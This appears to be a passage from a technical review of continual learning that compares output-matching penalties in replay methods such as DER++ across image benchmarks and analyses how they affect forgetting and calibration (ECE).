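The leftover term on the right appears because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. If the stored logits are 5, 2, 0 and 0 and the current ones are 6, 3, 1 and 1, MSE is 1 and KL is zero at any temperature. The leftover term cancels the part of the squared error that comes from this shift.

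When Kim and colleagues trained small networks to copy a larger one, the larger network's logits summed to nearly zero, but the sum of the small networks' logits moved further from zero as τ rose. They conclude that the leftover term hinders logit matching.

Chen, Wang and Chen (2021), in *Exploring the connection between knowledge distillation and logits matching*, argue that the assumption is easier to meet. They prove that the gradients of KL and cross-entropy sum to zero across the classes, and infer that a network's average logit stays at its initial value during training. KL and logit matching would then agree whenever both networks start with the same average logit, which is close to zero under common weight initialisations.

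Their inference conflicts with Kim and colleagues' measurements, probably because the zero-sum gradient fixes the total of the output weights attached to each feature in the last hidden layer, but training can still change the features themselves. In replay, both sets of logits come from the same network at different times, so the leftover term is probably small compared with the effect of temperature. For the forgotten cat, the leftover term is 0.125 and the squared-error part is 5.75.

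The direction of KL also matters less at high temperature. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL as the target distribution gets flatter, and dividing the logits by a high temperature flattens every target.

Matching logits exactly isn't always best. At lower temperatures, distillation largely ignores logits far below the average. Hinton and colleagues note that this could help, because ordinary training barely constrains those logits and they may be mostly noise. On handwritten digits, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results when the small network had at least 300 units per hidden layer. When it had 30, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best.

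### Ten penalties under one set-up

Bhat and colleagues started from ER, stored the network's logits with each buffered image, and added one of ten penalties at a time. Five were L1, L2, L∞, MSE and KL, and the other five encourage a looser kind of agreement. They kept the network, number of passes, batch size and buffer size the same for every penalty, and averaged each result over three runs with different random seeds. They used the same kinds of network as Buzzega and colleagues.

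ER with MSE is essentially DER++, since its implementation builds on Buzzega and colleagues' code. Its results are close to the original DER++ results, with 73.60% against 72.70% on CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images, and 18.04% against 19.38% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Four of the looser penalties come from self-supervised learning, which trains networks without labels, often by making their outputs similar for two altered versions of the same picture. Bhat and colleagues instead applied the penalties to the current and stored outputs for one buffered picture. They first scaled each output vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts.

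- SimCLR raises the similarity between a picture's present output and its own stored output, relative to the stored outputs of other pictures in the batch. It doesn't require the two outputs to be equal, and it can push apart two pictures of the same class.
- BYOL is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Doubling every logit costs nothing. Logits of 5, 2, 0 and 0 could become 10, 4, 0 and 0, which raises the probability of cat from 94% to 99.7%.
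- DINO applies softmax to the scaled vectors and uses the stored result as the target for cross-entropy.
- Barlow Twins looks at a whole batch. It pushes the correlation between present and stored scores for the same class towards 1, and between scores for different classes towards 0. Since similar classes such as cat and dog tend to have correlated scores, even a perfect copy of the old outputs would usually leave some penalty.

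The remaining option, mutual information (MI), measures how well the stored prediction can be inferred from the current one. Consistently swapping two classes would not change MI, so only the label term rules out such a swap.

The table gives final average accuracy, in per cent, on the three class-incremental benchmarks, with buffers of 200 and 500 pictures.

| Penalty added to ER | CIFAR-10, 200 | CIFAR-10, 500 | CIFAR-100, 200 | CIFAR-100, 500 | Tiny-ImageNet, 200 | Tiny-ImageNet, 500 |
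|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.19 | 60.93 | 21.40 | 28.02 | 8.57 | 10.08 |
| L1 | 65.33 | 74.39 | 28.74 | 40.40 | 10.29 | 15.59 |
| L2 | 63.04 | 72.95 | 29.72 | 40.92 | 9.32 | 13.77 |
| L∞ | 63.77 | 73.83 | 32.28 | 42.15 | 13.09 | 20.47 |
| MSE | 65.12 | 73.60 | 29.60 | 41.40 | 11.14 | 18.04 |
| KL | 57.78 | 70.50 | 21.86 | 27.91 | 8.46 | 10.22 |
| MI | 59.56 | 70.95 | 22.49 | 29.21 | 8.45 | 10.54 |
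| SimCLR | 60.19 | 74.26 | 24.75 | 31.26 | 10.16 | 13.93 |
| BYOL | 63.57 | 73.56 | 31.23 | 38.74 | 12.15 | 18.43 |
| DINO | 63.03 | 72.14 | 26.21 | 35.33 | 9.87 | 14.19 |
| Barlow Twins | 62.91 | 73.23 | 26.51 | 35.23 | 12.20 | 18.05 |

On CIFAR-10, every penalty improved ER by at least 9 points. The penalties differed much more on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have more classes. On those benchmarks, KL and MI did about as well as no penalty, and L∞ gave the best result in all four columns.

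The digit benchmarks gave a different order:

| Penalty added to ER | Rotated MNIST, 200 | Rotated MNIST, 500 | MNIST-360, 200 | MNIST-360, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.09 | 88.38 | 51.76 | 63.78 |
| L1 | 86.99 | 89.96 | 57.28 | 68.77 |
| L2 | 89.72 | 91.79 | 61.68 | 73.32 |
| L∞ | 90.01 | 92.22 | 61.03 | 70.89 |
| MSE | 90.78 | 92.74 | 59.04 | 71.64 |
| KL | 84.69 | 88.38 | 50.28 | 65.50 |
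| MI | 86.37 | 88.75 | 50.84 | 66.88 |
| SimCLR | 85.79 | 89.12 | 50.66 | 66.90 |
| BYOL | 89.26 | 91.17 | 54.42 | 66.87 |
| DINO | 86.78 | 88.08 | 47.16 | 62.41 |
| Barlow Twins | 88.65 | 91.08 | 53.02 | 67.03 |

MSE did best on Rotated MNIST and L2 did best on MNIST-360, where DINO scored below plain ER with both buffers. Bhat and colleagues also measured forward transfer on Rotated MNIST, which is the network's accuracy on a new rotation just before training on it, minus an untrained network's accuracy. With 500 stored images, forward transfer was 67.4 points for MSE and 67.3 for L∞, compared with 63.8 for ER and 62.8 for KL. Adding the MSE or L∞ penalty therefore improved on ER for digits at angles the network had not yet trained on.

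### Tiny buffers and longer sequences

Bhat and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with buffers of 10 to 100 images, and on CIFAR-100 with the classes split into more tasks. The CIFAR-100 tests use a buffer of 500 images, and the five-task results are in the first accuracy table.

| Penalty added to ER | CIFAR-10, buffer 10 | Buffer 20 | Buffer 50 | Buffer 100 | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
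|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.20 | 26.69 | 32.51 | 41.10 | 21.49 | 16.52 |
| L1 | 28.55 | 34.77 | 47.42 | 57.92 | 35.75 | 25.30 |
| L2 | 26.00 | 33.97 | 45.86 | 55.69 | 34.32 | 23.51 |
| L∞ | 27.91 | 33.32 | 47.84 | 57.67 | 38.03 | 25.05 |
| MSE | 30.21 | 32.55 | 45.27 | 56.09 | 36.20 | 22.25 |
| KL | 21.93 | 25.06 | 35.74 | 47.93 | 22.38 | 15.32 |
| MI | 23.51 | 29.10 | 36.13 | 50.19 | 22.73 | 17.40 |
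| SimCLR | 27.72 | 28.54 | 42.61 | 51.91 | 25.89 | 19.48 |
| BYOL | 29.04 | 35.40 | 43.62 | 55.73 | 35.84 | 22.99 |
| DINO | 24.96 | 34.36 | 39.65 | 52.60 | 30.24 | 20.49 |
| Barlow Twins | 25.24 | 33.54 | 42.92 | 54.48 | 31.07 | 18.79 |

With 50 or 100 stored pictures, L1, L∞ and MSE improved on ER by 13 to 17 points, far more than the variation between runs. With 10 or 20 pictures, the gains were smaller and the results noisy. A different penalty did best at each of the four buffer sizes (MSE, BYOL, L∞ and L1), so the ranking among the best penalties probably means little.

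A buffer of 10 pictures often has none from some classes, yet a penalty on stored outputs still helps. An experiment by Hinton and colleagues suggests how. They trained a small network to copy a larger one on handwritten digits after removing every 3 from the training pictures. The small network made 206 mistakes on the full test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 images of a 3. Raising its score for 3 by a constant 3.5 cut the total to 109, with only 14 on 3s. The network had learned what a 3 looks like from the soft targets for other digits, and its main remaining problem was that it scored the missing class too low, much like recency bias.

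On CIFAR-100, L∞ improved on ER by at least half with 5, 10 or 20 tasks. With 20 tasks, however, results for the penalties varied by 3 to 7 points between runs, so the difference between L1 (25.30%) and MSE (22.25%) is weak evidence for preferring either.

### Whether stricter penalties are better

Bhat and colleagues conclude that stricter penalties prevent forgetting better than looser ones. They suggest that losses such as SimCLR and DINO only bring the old and new outputs closer together, and that the remaining difference matters more when there are more classes.

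The CIFAR-100 results with 500 stored images fit this well. The four penalties that reach zero only when the old and new logits are identical scored between 40.4% and 42.2%, and the best of the others, BYOL, scored 38.7%. The Tiny-ImageNet results don't fit. With the same buffer size, BYOL reached 18.43% and Barlow Twins 18.05%, about the same as MSE and well above L1 at 15.59% and L2 at 13.77%.

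Strictness also can't explain why KL did so badly. KL is zero whenever the current logits equal the stored ones plus a constant, and BYOL is zero whenever they equal the stored ones times a positive number, so both leave the network one degree of freedom per image. Yet BYOL beat KL by 8 points on Tiny-ImageNet. MSE and L2 are both zero only at an exact match, since MSE is the square of L2 divided by the number of classes, but their results differ by more than 4 points. How strongly each distance pulls the outputs together at different gaps and the weight on the penalty seem to matter more than strictness.

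Bhat and colleagues also report accuracy on each task of CIFAR-10 with 500 stored pictures. Average forgetting over the first four tasks, calculated from these accuracies, was 41.5 points for ER. Among the penalties, it was lowest for Barlow Twins at 17.9 points, followed by SimCLR (18.8), L1 (20.6), MSE (22.0), L∞ (22.9), L2 (24.9) and KL (26.4).

These figures seem to come from one run per penalty, so small differences are unreliable. Still, the two lowest values come from looser losses. Barlow Twins and SimCLR also learned each new task slightly less well than MSE (about 90% compared with 92%), which is why their final accuracies are no higher.

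Results from other settings are mixed too. *Learning Representations for New Sound Classes With Continual Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) matched a network's internal representations of sounds to those of a saved copy. Squared error and KL both held the network so close to the copy that it learned new sounds less well, and neither improved overall results. A looser, similarity-based loss raised accuracy significantly when the network trained with labels.

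Zhu and Saligrama (2024), in *Deep Companion Learning*, found the opposite order when they penalised differences from past versions of a network during ordinary training on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 79.6% without a penalty, 80.5% with L1 or with InfoNCE (the loss behind SimCLR), 81.5% with KL and 82.4% with MSE. The training data did not arrive in stages, so these results show how well each penalty helps a network generalise but give little evidence about forgetting.

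### Why L∞ does well

It is surprising that L∞ works best, since it acts on only one of 200 logits at a time on Tiny-ImageNet. Bhat and colleagues suspect that it works by reducing task recency bias. After new training, an old picture's largest gap is likely to be in the score of a current class, which has risen, or of its own class, which has fallen. L∞ would then always correct the most important error. In the forgotten cat example, the largest gap is the one for horse.

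Deng and colleagues found that much of DER++'s lead over ER comes from keeping newer classes' scores low on old images, which supports this idea. The advantage of L∞ is also largest on Tiny-ImageNet, where ER's recency bias is most severe.

Two other results suggest the explanation is incomplete. In Rotated MNIST, every task contains all ten digits, so there are no newer classes to favour, yet L∞ came second to MSE with both buffers. On Tiny-ImageNet, L1 left slightly less recency bias than L∞ but scored 4.9 points lower.

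Another possibility is that L∞ leaves most logits free to change, which gives the network more room to learn while still keeping any single logit from drifting far. Bhat and colleagues did not test this directly. L∞ beat MSE by 2.4 points on Tiny-ImageNet with three runs each, which is only about two and a half times the standard error of that difference.

### Whether KL got a fair test

Bhat and colleagues attribute the poor results of KL to the information that softmax discards. That explanation fits the example in which dog and horse swap places, but it applies to KL at a temperature of 1, the only temperature they report.

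Kim and colleagues' experiments show how much the choice of distance could matter. They trained small image networks on CIFAR-100 to copy a larger one, using its outputs but no labels. One small network reached 72.68% accuracy when trained on labels alone. Training it to copy the larger network with KL gave 72.90% at a temperature of 1, 74.24% at 3 and 75.15% at 20. MSE gave 75.54%, and was best or tied for best for all five small networks tested. A high enough temperature therefore removed most of MSE's advantage over KL.

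Bhat and colleagues' results contain a similar comparison, because their DINO penalty, as they describe it, is close to forward KL with a separate temperature for each picture. It scales each vector of logits to a length of 1 before softmax, which is the same as dividing the vector by a temperature equal to its length, about 5.4 for the stored logits 5, 2, 0 and 0. It then uses cross-entropy, which has the same gradient as forward KL when the target is fixed. With 500 stored pictures, DINO scored 35.33% on CIFAR-100 and 14.19% on Tiny-ImageNet, against 27.91% and 10.22% for KL. DINO still scored lower than MSE on both, so a higher temperature may not completely close the gap between KL and MSE.

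*Logit Standardization in Knowledge Distillation* (2024) proposes a related method for ordinary distillation that makes the temperature depend on the standard deviation of each image's logits. It argues that the teacher and student don't need to share a temperature.

The best temperature is less clear from tests in continual learning. *DFIL* (2023), a method for detecting new kinds of deepfakes without forgetting old ones, used replay and soft targets. After a later dataset, average forgetting was 7.01 at a temperature of 20 and 8.16 at 30, although 30 had been better after the first two tasks. *Continual Learning* (2020) divided only the old network's outputs by the temperature, in a test where one network had to learn to act in three tasks. Scores were 0.76 at a temperature of 1, 0.68 at 0.1 and 0.77 at 0.01, but they varied by 0.13 or more, so the test can't show which temperature is best.

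The direction of KL may also have put it at a disadvantage. Buzzega and colleagues write forward KL, with the stored probabilities first, while Bhat and colleagues write reverse KL, with the current probabilities first. Reverse KL gives only a small gradient to classes whose probability has collapsed, so if Bhat and colleagues' code follows their formula, the penalty was weakest on the images the network had forgotten most.

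*A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning* (2024) also uses reverse KL, with the present output first. It expresses many output penalties as Bregman divergences, a family of distances that includes squared error and KL.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compared forward and reverse KL for training a language model with 546 million weights to match one with 1.82 billion. Cross-entropy on the data was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL, where lower is better. This is some evidence for forward KL, though the small model had no old tasks to forget.

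The comparison may also depend on β, the weight on the penalty. Bhat and colleagues tested nine values of β between 0.05 and 50 on Tiny-ImageNet, but only for MI, SimCLR and DINO. The best results were 10.56%, 14.81% and 14.23% respectively, all below those for MSE and L∞. They take this as evidence that their results are robust to the choice of β, but they did not include KL in the test.

KL's results were also suspiciously close to ER's in many tests. On Rotated MNIST with 500 stored images, for example, both averaged exactly 88.38%. A penalty with too small a weight or a nearly vanished gradient would produce this pattern. The evidence supports the narrow conclusion that KL at a temperature of 1 does poorly when there are many classes. It is still unknown whether forward KL with a tuned temperature and weight could match MSE in replay.

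In some settings the choice of distance hardly matters. In *Learning without Forgetting* (2016), which keeps no old images, Li and Hoiem tried several losses for matching old outputs and found cross-entropy with a temperature only slightly better than the other reasonable ones. What a method compares can matter too. In task-incremental tests, *A Closer Look at Knowledge Distillation with Features, Logits, and Gradients* (2022) found that squared error on logits gave higher accuracy than matching the network's internal features.

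### When squared error is a poor choice

Training with mean squared error (MSE) makes a network copy the stored outputs, including their mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this by stopping the larger network after 10 passes through CIFAR-100, when it classified only 53.77% of its training pictures correctly. The small network that copied it with MSE scored 49.20%, the lowest of all the losses they tried. With KL, the small network scored 51.36% at a temperature of 1 and 52.07% at 0.5. A low temperature makes the target depend mostly on the top class, so the small network copies less of the poorly trained network's noise.

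The same happened when they trained the larger network on CIFAR-100 with randomly changed labels. Once more than half of the labels were wrong, matching logits no longer helped, and KL with a temperature of 1 or below gave the best results.

MSE also did worst on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and where the larger network was well trained. A ResNet-50 scored 76.28% trained on labels alone, 77.52% with KL at a temperature of 20, and 75.84% with MSE.

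Weak targets are common in continual learning because DER stores some outputs early in a task. They are weakest in single-pass training, so the use of MSE may partly explain why DER++ gained so little over ER in Lin and colleagues' tests. MSE and L∞ have the best record in replay when networks train for many passes on each task. With short training or noisy labels, Kim and colleagues' results are a reason to also try forward KL, with the temperature and weight tuned on held-out data.

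## Effect on calibration

A network's confidence in an answer is the probability it gives to the class it chooses. Networks that learn continually will make mistakes, and reliable confidence helps users judge which answers to doubt. Buzzega et al. and Bhat et al. both report that matching stored outputs makes confidence more reliable and reduces forgetting.

Li, Piccoli and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*, give an example of why calibration matters. A user could ignore every answer below a chosen confidence and pass those cases to a person, but this works only if high confidence means a high chance of being right.

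### Measuring calibration

A network is calibrated if its confidence equals its chance of being right. Of all the pictures it classifies with 80% confidence, it should get 80% right. With ŷ for the predicted class, *y* for the true class and ĉ for the confidence, the condition is

$$P(\hat y=y\mid \hat c=c)=c\quad\text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Calibration can only be estimated, because a test set is limited and few pictures get exactly the same confidence. Researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one bar per bin. The bars reach the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence, if the network is calibrated, and fall below it if the network is overconfident.

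Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big\rvert$$

Here *B* is the number of bins, *n*_b the number of predictions in bin *b*, and *n* the total. Suppose a network classifies 100 pictures, which fall into three bins:

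| Confidence bin | Pictures | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| 70–80% | 30 | 76% | 60% | 16 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 98% | 80% | 18 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 16 + 0.5 × 18 = 14.8 points, usually written as 14.8%. The network is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, and both kinds of error raise the ECE in the same way.

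### Where ECE can mislead

A network can have a low ECE without being useful. If it gives every class a probability of 10% on a balanced ten-class test, its confidence is 10% on every example and its accuracy is also 10%. Its ECE is therefore zero, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Calibration errors can also cancel within a bin, which is a particular problem in continual learning. Suppose a network classifies 50 pictures from old tasks and 50 from the newest task, all with 85% confidence. It gets 70% of the old ones right and all of the new ones. Overall accuracy is 85%, so the ECE is zero, even though the network is overconfident by 15 points on old tasks and underconfident by 15 points on the new one.

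Yun, Choi and Han (2026), in *MT-CC*, trained a network with experience replay (ER) on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. At the end of training, the gap between confidence and accuracy was generally larger for old tasks than for the newest. *DATS* (2025) accounts for such differences by computing ECE separately for each task and then averaging.

The binning can affect the result too. Li and colleagues use 10 bins and some other studies use 15, so small differences between papers mean little. Yun and colleagues also report adaptive ECE, which sets the bins according to how the confidences are distributed, and static calibration error, which checks the probabilities of all classes instead of only the top one. (Some papers shorten adaptive ECE to AECE, while *DATS* uses the same letters for average ECE.)

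### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet

Buzzega and colleagues tracked ECE on Sequential Tiny-ImageNet throughout training. DER and DER++ had lower ECE than ER and Function Distance Regularization (FDR), without any correction after training. They conclude that DER's networks are less overconfident, but they plot the results as curves without exact values.

They suggest that storing logits in the middle of training, as DER does, contributes to this. An output stored early in a task tends to be less confident than one stored after the network has trained on the same picture for 50 passes. If the stored probability of the correct class is 70%, the penalty pulls the network back towards 70%, while the label pushes it towards 100%. The explanation is plausible, but their comparison with FDR, which stores outputs at the end of each task, doesn't isolate the effect of when outputs are stored.

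Bhat and colleagues measured ECE (lower is better) for ER and all ten of their penalties except L2. All the networks used a buffer of 500 images. The table also gives the average probability that each network assigned to the last of Tiny-ImageNet's ten tasks, which would be 0.10 if the probability were split evenly across tasks.

| Penalty added to ER | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, Tiny-ImageNet | Probability on last task, Tiny-ImageNet |
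|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.87 | 69.70 | 0.950 |
| L1 | 15.46 | 5.06 | 0.176 |
| L∞ | 16.93 | 4.95 | 0.205 |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | 16.17 | 29.30 | 0.384 |
| KL | 21.52 | 70.13 | 0.946 |
| Mutual information (MI) | 22.39 | 71.08 | 0.942 |
| SimCLR | 16.56 | 59.52 | 0.708 |
| BYOL | 15.17 | 13.78 | 0.267 |
| DINO | 19.84 | 55.81 | 0.737 |
| Barlow Twins | 14.04 | 11.74 | 0.280 |

On CIFAR-10, every penalty lowered ECE, and six of them cut it roughly in half. On Tiny-ImageNet, L1 and L∞ reduced ECE to almost zero, while KL and MI raised it slightly. Bhat and colleagues write that every penalty except MI improved calibration on Tiny-ImageNet, but their figure for KL doesn't support this.

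They also conclude that stricter penalties improve calibration. On Tiny-ImageNet, L1 and L∞ follow this pattern, but MSE doesn't. Its ECE was more than twice that of BYOL or Barlow Twins, which are both looser. On CIFAR-10, Barlow Twins gave the best result.

### Recency bias as a likely cause

On Tiny-ImageNet, L1 and L∞ left the least recency bias and gave the lowest ECE. MSE was in the middle on both measures, and ER, KL and MI did worst on both.

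The bias could produce confident mistakes. Only a tenth of the test pictures belong to the last task. Even if ER put all of its probability on that task's classes for those pictures, it would still have to put an average of about 94% on the same classes for pictures from earlier tasks, where they can't be right. The same calculation gives about 12% for L∞.

Recency bias alone isn't enough to produce a high ECE. If a network spread 95% of its probability evenly over the 20 newest classes, its confidence in its top class would be less than 5%. ER's networks must also concentrate their probability on one or a few of the new classes.

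The imbalance between new and buffered pictures could explain this. Training for 100 passes makes the network very confident about the new classes, and without a penalty on stored logits, nothing reduces that confidence when an old picture resembles one of them. The penalty reduces it by holding down the newer classes' scores on old pictures.

Giving the buffered labels more weight in ER, which didn't reduce recency bias on CIFAR-10, didn't improve calibration either:

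| Weight on buffered labels | Accuracy | ECE | Probability on last task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.65 | 31.80 | 0.456 |
| 2 | 55.14 | 33.73 | 0.529 |
| 5 | 56.14 | 31.74 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 47.62 | 39.67 | 0.489 |

Because the bias never fell, the experiment can't show whether reducing it would lower ECE by itself.

### How much of the gain is higher accuracy

A network can lower its ECE by becoming less confident or by becoming more accurate while its confidence stays the same. The penalty raises accuracy, so some of the improvement in ECE would happen even if the penalty had no effect on confidence.

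Bhat and colleagues don't report average confidence, but it is possible to estimate it from their accuracy and ECE. Let *O* be the part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins and *U* the part that comes from underconfident ones. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=O+U,\qquad \text{average confidence}-\text{accuracy}=O-U$$

If the network is overconfident in every bin, *U* is zero and average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. Otherwise, this sum exceeds average confidence by 2*U*. In the example with 100 pictures, accuracy is 70% and ECE is 14.8%, so the sum is 84.8%. Average confidence is actually 82.8%, because the underconfident bin contributes 1 point to *U*.

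The confidence columns in this table are estimates that assume *U* is zero. They aren't measurements by Bhat and colleagues.

| Penalty added to ER | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Estimated confidence, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Tiny-ImageNet | Estimated confidence, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 92.8 | 10.1 | 79.8 |
| KL | 70.5 | 92.0 | 10.2 | 80.4 |
| MSE | 73.6 | 89.8 | 18.0 | 47.3 |
| L∞ | 73.8 | 90.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 |
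| L1 | 74.4 | 89.9 | 15.6 | 20.7 |
| Barlow Twins | 73.2 | 87.3 | 18.1 | 29.8 |

On CIFAR-10, MSE lowered ECE by 15.7 points. Higher accuracy accounts for 12.7 of these points and lower confidence for only 3.0. The networks were still about 90% confident on average but classified only about 74% of the images correctly. For KL, higher accuracy accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

On Tiny-ImageNet, L∞ lowered ECE by 64.8 points. Higher accuracy explains only 10.4 points of that drop. Average confidence fell from about 80% to about 25%, much closer to the network's accuracy of 20.5%. MSE also lowered confidence substantially, but left it almost 30 points above accuracy. KL had no noticeable effect on accuracy or confidence.

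The estimates depend on two assumptions. One is that the networks are overconfident in every bin, which Yun and colleagues' results for ER support. Their ECE was 28.51 on CIFAR-10 and 45.72 on Tiny-ImageNet, and their adaptive ECE was 28.49 and 45.72. We would expect such close agreement if every bin were overconfident, because ECE would then be the same however the bins were drawn. Their ER networks also had an estimated confidence of 93.8% on CIFAR-10, close to the 92.8% for Bhat and colleagues' networks.

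The other assumption is that the accuracies and ECEs describe the same networks. Bhat and colleagues average their accuracies over three runs, but the ECEs may come from a single run. Their CIFAR-10 accuracies for individual tasks allow a check. These average 62.6% for ER and 74.6% for MSE, which would put confidence at 94.5% and 90.8%. Confidence then drops by 3.7 points instead of 3.0, still much less than the gain in accuracy.

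For Tiny-ImageNet, the conclusion holds even if some bins are underconfident. *U* can't exceed the network's overall accuracy, because a bin's accuracy can't be above its confidence by more than the accuracy itself. ER's accuracy was 10.1%, so its average confidence was at least 79.8 − 2 × 10.1, or about 60%. L∞'s average confidence was at most 25.4%, because underconfident bins would only lower it. The penalty therefore reduced average confidence by at least 34 percentage points.

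A fall in average confidence doesn't show that the network has become better at giving its wrong predictions lower confidence than its correct ones. When a network is badly overconfident, lowering its confidence on every image, as temperature scaling does after training, would also reduce ECE.

### Four further benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared DER++ with ordinary replay, plain sequential training and joint training on four benchmarks. They averaged the results over three random seeds, used 10 bins for ECE and didn't give the networks the task's identity at test time.

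| Benchmark | What arrives | Network | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | Handwritten digits, 5 tasks of 2 classes | One hidden layer | 2,000 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | Colour photographs, 10 tasks of 10 classes | ResNet-110 | 4,000 |
| EuroSAT | Satellite pictures of land use, 5 tasks of 2 classes | ResNet-50 | 2,000 |
| Atari | Frames from 5 video games, one game per task | DQN, a network designed for playing such games | 4,000 |

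In the Atari benchmark, the network takes four consecutive frames as input and predicts which action a trained game-playing program would choose. Each game provides 200,000 examples. Every game has the same set of possible actions, but some actions are common in one game and never occur in another.

Li and colleagues used the Avalanche library's version of DER++. They first compared it with the original on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet and found no difference in accuracy. The table gives their results before any calibration correction, with standard deviations for the two replay methods' ECE.

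| Benchmark | Accuracy, replay | Accuracy, DER++ | ECE, replay | ECE, DER++ | ECE, joint training | ECE, plain sequential training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 91.0 | 92.7 | 3.77 ± 0.32 | 1.96 ± 0.42 | 4.53 | 70.31 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 40.4 | 35.2 | 38.42 ± 5.95 | 36.45 ± 4.09 | 14.60 | 72.44 |
| EuroSAT | 80.6 | 77.4 | 11.07 ± 2.09 | 11.29 ± 1.67 | 4.45 | 76.57 |
| Atari | 29.3 | 32.4 | 48.94 ± 0.68 | 12.51 ± 0.65 | 2.20 | 34.60 |

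DER++ was clearly better calibrated than replay on Atari and somewhat better on Split MNIST. On Split CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT, the two methods were about equal, with differences well within the variation between runs. On the three class-incremental benchmarks, replay itself made a much larger difference than the stored outputs, cutting the ECE of plain sequential training by 34 to 67 points.

On Split MNIST, the same estimate of confidence is 94.7% for both methods, so DER++'s ECE is lower by almost exactly as much as its accuracy is higher. On Split CIFAR-100, the estimate is 78.8% for replay and 71.6% for DER++. DER++ was less confident there but also less accurate, so ECE hardly changed.

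On Atari, average confidence fell from about 78% to about 45%, while accuracy rose by only 3 points. Atari is also the only benchmark where replay had a higher ECE than plain sequential training, although replay was more accurate. One possible reason is that repeated training on 4,000 stored examples led the network to give those frames very high probabilities. The stored outputs in DER++ would limit this.

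An Atari network's set of actions is fixed, so it can't favour new classes over old ones, but it can still favour actions that were common in the latest game. The result therefore suggests that stored outputs can improve calibration even when no new classes are added, but it doesn't rule out a form of recency bias.

Li and colleagues' buffer held 200 pictures per class on EuroSAT and Split MNIST, whereas Bhat and colleagues' held 50 on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on Tiny-ImageNet. Replay has less recency bias when the buffer is large, so the penalty has less to correct. This may explain the result on EuroSAT. It is a weaker explanation for Split CIFAR-100, where the buffer held 40 pictures per class and both methods remained badly overconfident.

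The weight on the stored logits may also matter. Li and colleagues chose it separately for each benchmark: 0.5 for Atari, 0.3 for Split MNIST, 0.2 for Split CIFAR-100 and 0.1 for EuroSAT. The relative reduction in ECE follows the same order, at 74%, 48%, 5% and −2%. This could easily be a coincidence, because there are only four benchmarks and they also differ in their networks and number of classes. Varying the weight on a single benchmark would test this.

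Li and colleagues conclude that continual learning methods don't produce calibrated networks by themselves. *SAMix* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites the same results as evidence that reducing forgetting isn't enough to ensure calibration. Both conclusions fit three of the benchmarks, where joint training had far lower ECE than either replay method. But on Split MNIST, DER++ and replay both had lower ECE than joint training.

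### Distillation from a saved network

Yun and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into ten tasks, trained a ResNet-18 and averaged three runs. Their results allow a comparison between ER and iCaRL, which matches the outputs of a saved copy of the old network instead of stored outputs. The ECEs in the table are before any correction, and the confidences are again estimated as accuracy plus ECE.

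| Buffer | Accuracy, ER | Accuracy, iCaRL | ECE, ER | ECE, iCaRL | Estimated confidence, ER | Estimated confidence, iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 32.9 | 44.1 | 29.95 | 22.85 | 62.8 | 66.9 |
| 10,000 | 41.2 | 49.3 | 22.46 | 17.91 | 63.7 | 67.2 |
| 20,000 | 49.5 | 54.2 | 16.39 | 12.94 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

iCaRL had the lower ECE at all three buffer sizes, by between 3.5 and 7.1 points. Its advantage in accuracy was larger, between 4.7 and 11.2 points, so its networks were probably slightly more confident than ER's. All of the improvement in calibration can therefore come from getting more answers right.

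A larger buffer helped in the same way. Increasing it from 5,000 to 20,000 images cut ER's ECE by 13.6 points and raised its accuracy by 16.7 points, while its estimated confidence rose by about 3 points. iCaRL also differs from ER in how it chooses its stored images, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

*Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for 2D XRD Interpretation Using Simulated and Experimental Data* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates replay from distillation more carefully. Its network identifies which of three crystal structures a material has from X-ray diffraction images, the patterns that X-rays make after passing through the material. The data arrive in four blocks, and new materials appear over time while the three classes stay the same, which makes this a domain-incremental problem.

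Wang and colleagues compared five ways of updating the same network:

- joint retraining on all the data so far;
- fine-tuning, which trains only on the newest block;
- replay from a buffer of 128 images, half of them simulated and half from real experiments;
- distillation without a buffer, in the style of Learning without Forgetting;
- replay with distillation, in which the network also matches a saved copy's outputs and internal features on the buffered images.

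They ran each strategy with three random seeds and three orders of the blocks, and computed ECE with 15 bins. The table gives results on the experimental images. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −log *p* for the correct class, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. Lower is better for both measures.

| Strategy | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint retraining | 99.4 | 0.88 ± 1.12 | 0.017 |
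| Replay with distillation | 98.3 | 6.58 ± 1.67 | 0.088 |
| Replay only | 97.5 | 6.82 ± 2.15 | 0.100 |
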